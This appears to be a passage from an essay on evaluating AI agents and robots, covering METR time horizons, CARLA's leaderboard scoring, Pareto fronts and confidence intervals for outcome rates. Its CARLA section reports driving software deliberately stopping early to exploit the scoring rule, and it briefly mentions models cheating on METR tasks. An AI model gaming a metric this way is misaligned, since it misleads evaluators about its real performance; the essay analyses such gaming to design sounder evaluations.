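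METR generally sets the length of a task by averaging the times of the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of horizons across model generations changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A summary can therefore measure progress well even if it measures individual models poorly, as long as its errors affect all models similarly.

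Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans take to do them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading each horizon together with plots that show how well the curve fits the data.

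METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help evaluators estimate long time horizons, but they still have to decide how to score attempts that cheat.

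### A driving score that rewarded stopping

CARLA's leaderboard for self-driving software shows how a published price can change what the entrants do. Its main metric, the driving score, is

driving score = R × P,

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The leaderboard then averages the scores of all routes.

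Under the rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied P by a fixed factor. The factor was 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light or for a scenario timeout (a four-minute blockage). Two scenario timeouts multiplied the score by 0.49, which lowered it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian did.

Suppose one car completes its route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light. Its score is 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. Another car drives 40% of the route without an infraction and then parks until the simulator ends the run. Its score is 40, so it ranks above the car that finished.

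Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping early pays. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction that the car completes, and I the average factor by which each kilometre's infractions multiply the score. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the expected score is about

100x × I^(xL).

The first part grows in proportion to the distance, but the second shrinks exponentially. The score is highest at x = −1/(L ln I), and when this value is below 1, the car scores higher by stopping before the end. For routes of 10.3 kilometres, this happens when I is below 0.907. A car that made no other mistakes would reach this threshold by running one red light every 3.7 kilometres.

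Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that I was 0.43 for their own software, TF++. The formula then gives these scores:

| Distance before stopping | Expected driving score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3.2 |
| 1 km | 4.2 |
| 1.18 km (the best point) | 4.2 |
| 2 km | 3.6 |
| 5 km | 0.7 |
| 10.3 km (the whole route) | 0.02 |

They tested this on 20 long routes, with three evaluations of each version:

| Version of TF++ | Route completed | Average penalty P | Driving score |
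|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops after about 1 km | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold while the car covered only a sixth of the distance and drove no better. The full drives scored higher than the formula predicts, presumably because infractions were spread unevenly and a few routes went well.

In the 2024 CARLA Challenge, the researchers had their car stop after 1.5 kilometres, and it came first in one track and second in the other. The best competing entry they list completed 18.1% of its routes. They infer that every good entry stopped early in some way, intentionally or not. CARLA later confirmed that entrants had been ending their drives on purpose to raise their scores. Low completion alone would not have shown this, because it could also mean that a car got stuck.

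The flaw depends on route length. Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested TF++ on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. At that length, the formula favors stopping early only if I is below about 0.001, so even a very bad driver should continue. A scoring rule that works on short tests can therefore fail on longer ones.

A table of how the routes ended would have quickly exposed the strategy of stopping early. The simulator shuts down a route when the car has done nothing for 180 seconds and records that the agent was blocked. A car that stops early would end nearly all its routes this way and never reach the destination.

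### How CARLA changed the price

In March 2025, CARLA introduced version 2.1 of the leaderboard to remove the incentive. The driving score is still R × P, but CARLA now calculates the penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their coefficient. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, and 0.4 for a red light or a scenario timeout. The car that hit a pedestrian and ran a red light now scores 100/(1 + 1.0 + 0.4) = 41.7, just ahead of the parked car's 40.

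If infractions occur at a steady rate, driving further now always raises the score. Let a be the sum of the infraction coefficients that a car would accumulate over the whole route. After a fraction x of the route, its score is 100x/(1 + ax), which increases with x for any a. The gain can still be small. With a = 10, a car scores 5.0 after a tenth of the route and 9.1 at the end.

The change doesn't completely remove the incentive, because real hazards aren't spread evenly. Suppose a car has driven 60% of its route without an infraction and is likely to hit a pedestrian at a busy crossing ahead. It scores 60 if it stops for good before the crossing, but 50 if it drives on, hits one pedestrian and finishes the route. Software that could recognize such places would still score higher by stopping before them.

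Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which divides the number of infractions by the distance driven. The score then becomes about 100xI, which rises in proportion to the distance. In their test, this gave the version of TF++ that stopped early a much lower score than the one that drove on. But on a long route, each infraction lowers the score less. A car that hits one pedestrian in ten kilometres and finishes would score 93 with the old factor of 0.5, or 79 with the harsher factors they used in their test. Both remedies discourage stopping by reducing the penalty for at least some dangerous driving, so both still require a decision about how much a collision should lower the score.

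In both versions of CARLA's rules, completing a route but hitting one pedestrian earns 50 points, the same as driving half the route without an infraction, though few people would consider the two results equally good. Readers who disagree with this weighting can calculate their own score, because the results file for each route lists the infractions separately. Recalculating is useful even for readers who accept the weighting, because CARLA's sample file shows a penalty of 0.8 for a single red light, while the current formula gives 0.71.

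### Leaving the prices open

Evaluators can avoid choosing weights for the outcomes by reporting the Pareto front, which shows which agents could be the best choice. An agent is on the front if no other agent is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. C and D are both on the front for irreversible failures and timeouts, because each is better than the other on one of them. An agent with 25% irreversible failures and 10% timeouts would not be on the front, because C is better on both.

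The front removes clearly inferior agents, but an agent that remains may never be the best choice. Suppose agent E succeeds in 68% of episodes, fails irreversibly in 10% and times out in 22%. It is on the front because it has fewer timeouts than D and fewer irreversible failures than C. But its cost is 10k + 22, which is higher than C's for any k below 1.6 and higher than D's for any k above 0.6, so C or D always has a lower cost. A robot that never moves is also on the front, since no other robot can have fewer collisions, even though nobody should use it.

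Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, combine a Pareto front with a range of weights. Their benchmark contains industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power plants or managing a supply chain, in which an agent earns rewards and incurs costs for breaking constraints. They argue that a single number can hide the trade-off between the two. For each problem, they first find the algorithms on the Pareto front. They then calculate

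S = αR − (1 − α)C

for 101 values of α from 0 to 1, where R is the reward and C the cost of violations, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At α = 0 only violations matter, and at α = 1 only reward does. The algorithm that wins for the largest share of the weights counts as the best for that problem.

They compared eight algorithms on eight test problems. These are the results for four of the algorithms:

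| Algorithm | Within the violation limit | On the Pareto front | Best over most weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPOLag | 5 problems | 7 problems | 3 problems |
| SACLag | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For inventory management and one of the production-scheduling problems, only one algorithm was on the front. It beat all the others on both reward and violations, so it is the best choice however the two are weighted. For blending raw materials, five of the eight algorithms were on the front, and the choice depends on how much the user cares about violations.

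The front also includes algorithms that exceed the benchmark's limit on constraint violations. TRPOLag was on the front for seven problems but stayed within the limit on only five, so it exceeded the limit on at least two of the problems where it was on the front. CPO stayed within the limit on four problems but was on the front for only one.

Picking one winner across the range of weights again requires a judgment about how much reward matters relative to safety. Counting all values of α equally assumes that a user who cares only about reward is as likely as one who cares only about safety. The rescaling also affects the choice, and Ramanujam and colleagues warn that it can shrink large differences in violations and favor algorithms with high rewards.

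For example, suppose algorithm X has a reward of 100 and a violation cost of 50, while Y has 80 and 10. If only these two are compared, rescaling turns both differences into 1, and X ranks first for half of the weights. Now add Z, with a reward of 0 and a violation cost of 1,000. Z is worse than both on each measure, but it stretches both scales. The difference between X and Y becomes 0.2 in reward and only 0.04 in violation cost, so X ranks first for 83% of the weights. Showing the original values next to the front avoids this problem.

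### The case for one rule fixed in advance

If the weights on each outcome are left open, developers can each choose the ones that suit them. With agents C and D, one company could truthfully advertise the higher success rate and the other the lower breakage rate. PhAIL's results could be used to rank any of three policies first. If the organizers of a test publish one scoring rule before anyone submits results, nobody can choose the rule after seeing who would win. A fixed rule also lets people track progress from year to year. The stated purpose of CARLA's leaderboard is fair, reproducible and simple comparison.

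METR's evaluation shows the value of such a rule. Counting cheating as failure was already its standard method, so readers had little reason to suspect that METR chose 11.3 hours over 270 to make this model look weak. METR also published the other two figures, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule.

The main counterargument comes from CARLA. Because its rule was public and applied to everyone, entrants could look for its weak point and had a reason to. The organizers then had to either keep a bad rule or change it and make new scores incomparable with old ones. They advise against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

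A sensible compromise is to rank agents by one rule fixed in advance and publish the outcome rates so others can calculate their own rankings. For C and D, that means publishing three percentages per agent, from which a buyer can quickly calculate the break-even weight. But publishing the rates doesn't undo the effects of a bad rule. Anyone could rescore the old CARLA entries with the new formula, but many of those cars had parked early on purpose, so nobody can tell from their records how they would have driven the rest of the route.

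## How many episodes are needed, and what should a report contain?

A buyer who compares published outcome rates also needs to know how much those rates could vary by chance. Suppose agent A's 30 safety violations in 1,000 episodes were all collisions with a worker's hand. Another 1,000 episodes with the same arm could easily produce 22 or 38 collisions.

### Several rates from the same episodes

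If the episodes are independent and each has the same chances p₁, p₂, …, pₖ of its k possible endings, the counts follow a multinomial distribution. The probability of getting exactly n₁ episodes with the first ending, n₂ with the second and so on is

N! / (n₁! n₂! … nₖ!) × p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × … × pₖ^nₖ.

Each outcome rate nᵢ/N has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. The covariance between two different rates is −pᵢpⱼ/N, which follows from the covariance matrix in *Declarative Statistics* (2017). It is negative because each episode has only one outcome, so an extra collision means one fewer of some other outcome. For agent A, which succeeded in 70% of episodes and failed irreversibly in 25%, the correlation between these two rates is about −0.88.

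Ignoring the correlation between two rates makes the gap between them look too certain. Agent A's success rate is 45 points above its rate of irreversible failures, with a 95% margin of 5.4 points. Treating the two rates as independent would give a margin of 3.9 points.

The covariances also determine the uncertainty of a weighted cost. If ending j costs wⱼ, the average cost per episode has variance

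(Σ wⱼ²pⱼ − (Σ wⱼpⱼ)²) / N.

If an irreversible failure is penalized twice as heavily as a timeout, the average penalty per episode is 0.47 for agent C and 0.35 for agent D. After 100 episodes each, the difference is 0.12 ± 0.20, so C could still have the lower average penalty. After 1,000 episodes each, the difference is 0.12 ± 0.06.

### An interval for one rate, or for all of them

The usual choice for a single rate p̂ from n episodes is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives as

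(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler formula p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) has zero width when an event never occurs, as if ten episodes without a crash proved that crashes were impossible. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 10 runs from 0% to 28%. For agent A's 30 collisions in 1,000 episodes, it runs from 2.11% to 4.25%.

Each 95% interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so with five endings the chance that at least one interval misses can approach 25%. The Bonferroni method, explained in *Multiple testing* (2026), divides the permitted 5% among the intervals. With five endings, each gets a 99% interval (z = 2.576), and the chance of any miss is at most 5%. The collision interval widens to 1.9–4.7%. Using this method with the Wilson formula gives the intervals Goodman proposed in 1965. An older method by Quesenberry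 and Hurst gives a wider collision interval of 1.7–5.2%.

An evaluator who named one rate in advance as the main result can give it an ordinary 95% interval. If readers can pick whichever rate looks most striking, the wider intervals are safer.

### Rare events

Suppose a robot has no collisions in 50 episodes. If its true collision rate were 5.8%, it would still have a 5% chance of such a clean record, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%. In general, the upper bound after N episodes without an event is

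1 − δ^(1/N),

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A quick approximation is 3/N. This is a one-sided bound, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would be about 7%.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Episodes needed, all without a collision |
|---|---|
| Collision rate below 5% | 59 |
| Collision rate below 1% | 299 |
| Collision rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single collision raises these numbers considerably. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculated in *CORE-RL* how many episodes are needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. The answer is 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred.

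An evaluation can therefore be large enough to compare success rates but too small to compare safety. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 episodes per policy. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the two policies also hit people in 2% and 4% of episodes. In 356 episodes each, they would have about 7 and 14 collisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.0% to 4.0% and 2.4% to 6.5%. Detecting this difference equally reliably would take about 1,140 episodes per policy.

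More episodes don't help if the definition of a violation is too loose. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes at each of nine noise settings to test a policy trained with a safety penalty, and counted an episode as unsafe if its total cost exceeded a budget of 100. The upper bound on the failure rate averaged 3.3%, but with a budget of 25 it averaged 47.5%.

### Ten thousand episodes can be ten observations

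All these formulas assume independent episodes. That is reasonable for a claim about one trained policy if each episode starts from a fresh random situation. A claim about the training algorithm needs several training runs, because the same algorithm can produce a good policy with one random seed and a bad one with another. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, compares this to research on rats in mazes, where sending one rat through a maze a thousand times gives a precise result for that rat but little information about its subspecies.

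Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026), in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a box into a circle by imitating demonstrations. They trained the same design three times, changing only the initial network and the order of the data. The three policies succeeded in 10, 23 and 5 of 195 scenarios, or 5.1%, 11.8% and 2.6%. Pooling the 585 episodes would give a success rate of 6.5%, but its interval of 4.8% to 8.8% contains only one of the three rates, so they reported the policies separately.

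The effect can be much larger in safety results. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a vertical loop without rising above three metres. They trained each algorithm ten times and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes. With SAC-Lagrangian, which penalizes violations during training, 58.6% of the 10,000 episodes were safe. The middle half of the training runs averaged 64.3%, and the 95% interval for that average ran from 19% to 100%. If the episodes were independent, the margin of error on the 58.6% would be only about one percentage point.

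Pooling episodes does little harm when the training runs agree. In a lane-keeping task from the same paper, a method called MPS was safe in 97.8% of episodes, and the interval based on training runs was 97.5% to 98.2%. Treating the episodes as independent gives almost the same interval.

With m training runs and n episodes per run, the variance of the average rate is

σ²/m + w/(mn),

where σ² is the variance of the true rate between training runs and w is the average of p(1 − p) within them. Suppose the success rate averages 70% and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points:

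| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Using five times as many training runs improves the estimate a lot, whereas ten times as many episodes barely improve it. Training usually takes most of the time and compute, so few researchers can do 50 runs, but they can still calculate the error correctly with fewer. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), a paper on robots that catch moving objects, used five training runs of 100 episodes each and calculated its standard errors from the five run averages rather than the 500 episodes.

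An evaluator can calculate each outcome rate for every training run, average over tasks if there are several, and then average over runs. A confidence interval can come from the bootstrap, in which a program draws whole training runs at random with replacement, recalculates the averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The rates still add up to 100% because each run's outcomes stay together. The bootstrap is unreliable with only a handful of runs, so in that case it is better to report each run's rates.

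Many researchers prefer the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the training runs, because one odd run can't distort it. But for safety, the odd run may be the most important one. In the quadrotor task, the CPO algorithm was safe in 70.0% of all episodes, but its interquartile mean was 83.3%. Patterson and colleagues also advise caution about dropping outlying runs. Trimming each outcome separately can also drop different runs for each outcome, and the rates then no longer add up to 100%.

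The same reasoning applies to tasks and objects. If the claim concerns a fixed set of tasks, more episodes on each task make the estimate more precise. If it concerns objects the robot has never handled, the number of objects matters most. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that 100 trials, five on each of 20 objects, give a margin of about 20 points. A margin of 10 points takes about 93 objects. If a robot works through a series of jobs without a reset, each job depends on how the previous one left the scene, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) advises evaluators to treat the whole series as one observation or model the dependence between jobs.

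### Comparing policies from the same starting states

Some starting states are harder than others, and a policy may look worse only because it got more of the hard ones. Running both policies from the same states removes this source of error. Suppose policies X and Y each run once from the same 100 states:

| | Y succeeds | Y doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| X succeeds | 60 | 15 |
| X doesn't | 5 | 20 |

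X succeeds in 75% of episodes and Y in 65%. Let b be the number of states from which only X succeeds and c the number from which only Y does. The difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

This gives 10 ± 8.5 points. If the policies had run from two separate sets of 100 states, the margin would have been 12.6 points and the comparison would have been inconclusive.

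*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates how many episodes pairing saves when the success rates are 50% and 70%. Two separate samples need 93 episodes per policy. Matched pairs need 57 if the policies' outcomes differ on 30% of the states, but 96 if they differ on half, so pairing helps only when the policies tend to fail on the same states. On a physical robot, someone also has to recreate each state. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the operator did this by moving the objects to match a picture of the desired scene laid over the live camera image.

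Pairing is even more useful when every episode's ending is recorded, because it can then show where X's advantage comes from, which two separate lists of rates can't. Suppose Y timed out from 25 of the states, and X succeeded from 15 of these and hit someone from the other 10. X's advantage then comes from pressing on where Y waits, which also causes ten collisions.

The number of episodes has to be fixed in advance. If there is no real difference, an evaluator who tests for one at five points and stops at the first significant result will still find one about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. Sequential tests, which *Careful Examination* used, correct for this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* adds that reports on evaluations that stopped early shouldn't use Wilson intervals, which assume a fixed sample size.

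### Categories chosen after seeing the results

Two policies run for 500 episodes each:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a person | 16 | 14 |
| Hit a wall | 9 | 20 |
| All collisions | 25 | 34 |

The difference in all collisions isn't significant (p = 0.23), but the difference in wall collisions is (p = 0.04). If the first policy's developers look at the table and then decide to report only wall collisions, they can claim a significant safety improvement. Five endings can be divided into two groups in 15 ways, and each division provides another chance of a false positive.

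The evaluator should fix the categories and the main comparison before the first episode, as with the order of precedence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also passes on the advice that someone other than the author of the criteria should score the runs. Evaluators will still discover endings they hadn't expected. They should report these, say that they added the category afterwards, and test any claim about it on new episodes.

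### Successes in a third of a second

Kshirsagar and Rypkema's box task originally had 200 scenarios. The arm had 15 seconds to place the box, and every failure lasted the full 15 seconds. But in five scenarios, the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. The same five scenarios ended this way in every evaluation whose results they had kept, whichever policy controlled the arm. In the scenario they illustrate, the box started directly above the goal and both arms stayed still.

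A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%. This error would be small for a good policy, but it nearly doubled the success rate of the weakest of the three policies, from 2.6% to 5.0%. Six other evaluations had no genuine successes and would also have shown 2.5%.

The researchers found the fault because they had the length of each episode. Neither the success rate alone nor a larger sample could have revealed it. They excluded every success that took less than a second, watched the recordings of the rest, and published the rates both with and without the five scenarios. They made this rule for their benchmark, but it removed the same scenarios for every policy, so it didn't favor any of them.

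### A model table

This is how a report on agent A might look, with some invented details added. The intervals hold for all five endings together.

| Ending | Episodes | Rate | 95% interval | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 700 | 70.0% | 66.1% to 73.6% | 11 s |
| Irreversible failure | 250 | 25.0% | 21.6% to 28.7% | 6 s |
| Safety violation that ended the episode | 30 | 3.0% | 1.9% to 4.7% | 5 s |
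| Timeout | 20 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.5% | 25 s |
| Infrastructure failure | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% to 0.7% | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 100.0% | | |

The table and the text below it should state:

- The total, and what it is a sample of. Here it is 1,000 episodes with one trained policy, from random starting positions, with the number fixed in advance so that short episodes aren't over-counted. Nobody can calculate an interval without the total, yet *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that 19 of 89 papers with real-robot experiments never gave a number of trials.
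- Each rate with its interval, and the type of interval. Otherwise readers may take the difference between 2% and 3% as seriously as the difference between 25% and 70%.
- The limit and the reason for it. Agent A has 25 seconds because the next cup then arrives, so a timeout is a failure. If the limit had only saved computing time, readers would need to know that up to 72% of episodes might have succeeded.
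- The precedence rule. The first event that ends an episode determines its category, and in a tie a safety violation outranks an irreversible failure, which outranks a success. Another evaluator could get different rates from the same recordings without this rule.
- Violations among successes. The arm exceeded its grip-force limit in 45 of the 700 successes, or 6.4% (4.8% to 8.5%). GS and colleagues show how much this item can matter. In one of their tests, a policy trained with PPO reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6% of them.
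- Excluded runs. There are none here. A camera fault interrupted six runs, and the evaluator repeated each once from the same starting position, under a rule set in advance. Readers who distrust the repeats can work out how much six episodes could change.
- The time to each ending. An unusually fast success may point to a fault in the benchmark, and an average over all episodes can mislead. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, warn that an agent can seem efficient because its failed runs end early.

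If the claim is about an algorithm, the report should also give the number of training runs and the rates for each.

### Space, small samples and selective reading

A paper comparing ten policies can give each policy a single cell instead of a full table. A cell with "700 / 250 / 30 / 20 / 0" contains everything a reader needs to calculate the rates and intervals. The limit, the precedence rule and the treatment of broken runs are usually the same for all ten policies, so the paper can state them once. The times and violations can go in an appendix, or in a file with one line per episode.

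Small samples can make the rates of individual failure types very imprecise. If a robot has one collision in 20 attempts, the interval for its collision rate runs from 0.9% to 23.6%, which is almost useless for judging its safety. Leaving out the collision rate would hide this uncertainty from readers without reducing it. Splitting failures by type doesn't change the success count or its ordinary interval. Requiring all the intervals to hold together does reduce precision, widening agent A's success interval from 67.1–72.8% to 66.1–73.6%. Evaluators can merge a very rare ending with a similar one if the evaluation plan already allowed it.

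Selective reading is harder to prevent, since a company can still advertise whichever of the five rates suits it. But if the report contained only a success rate, competitors would have no figures to respond with. Naming the main outcome in advance makes selective advertising easier to spot, and an interval that holds for all five rates at once is still valid for the one the company picked.
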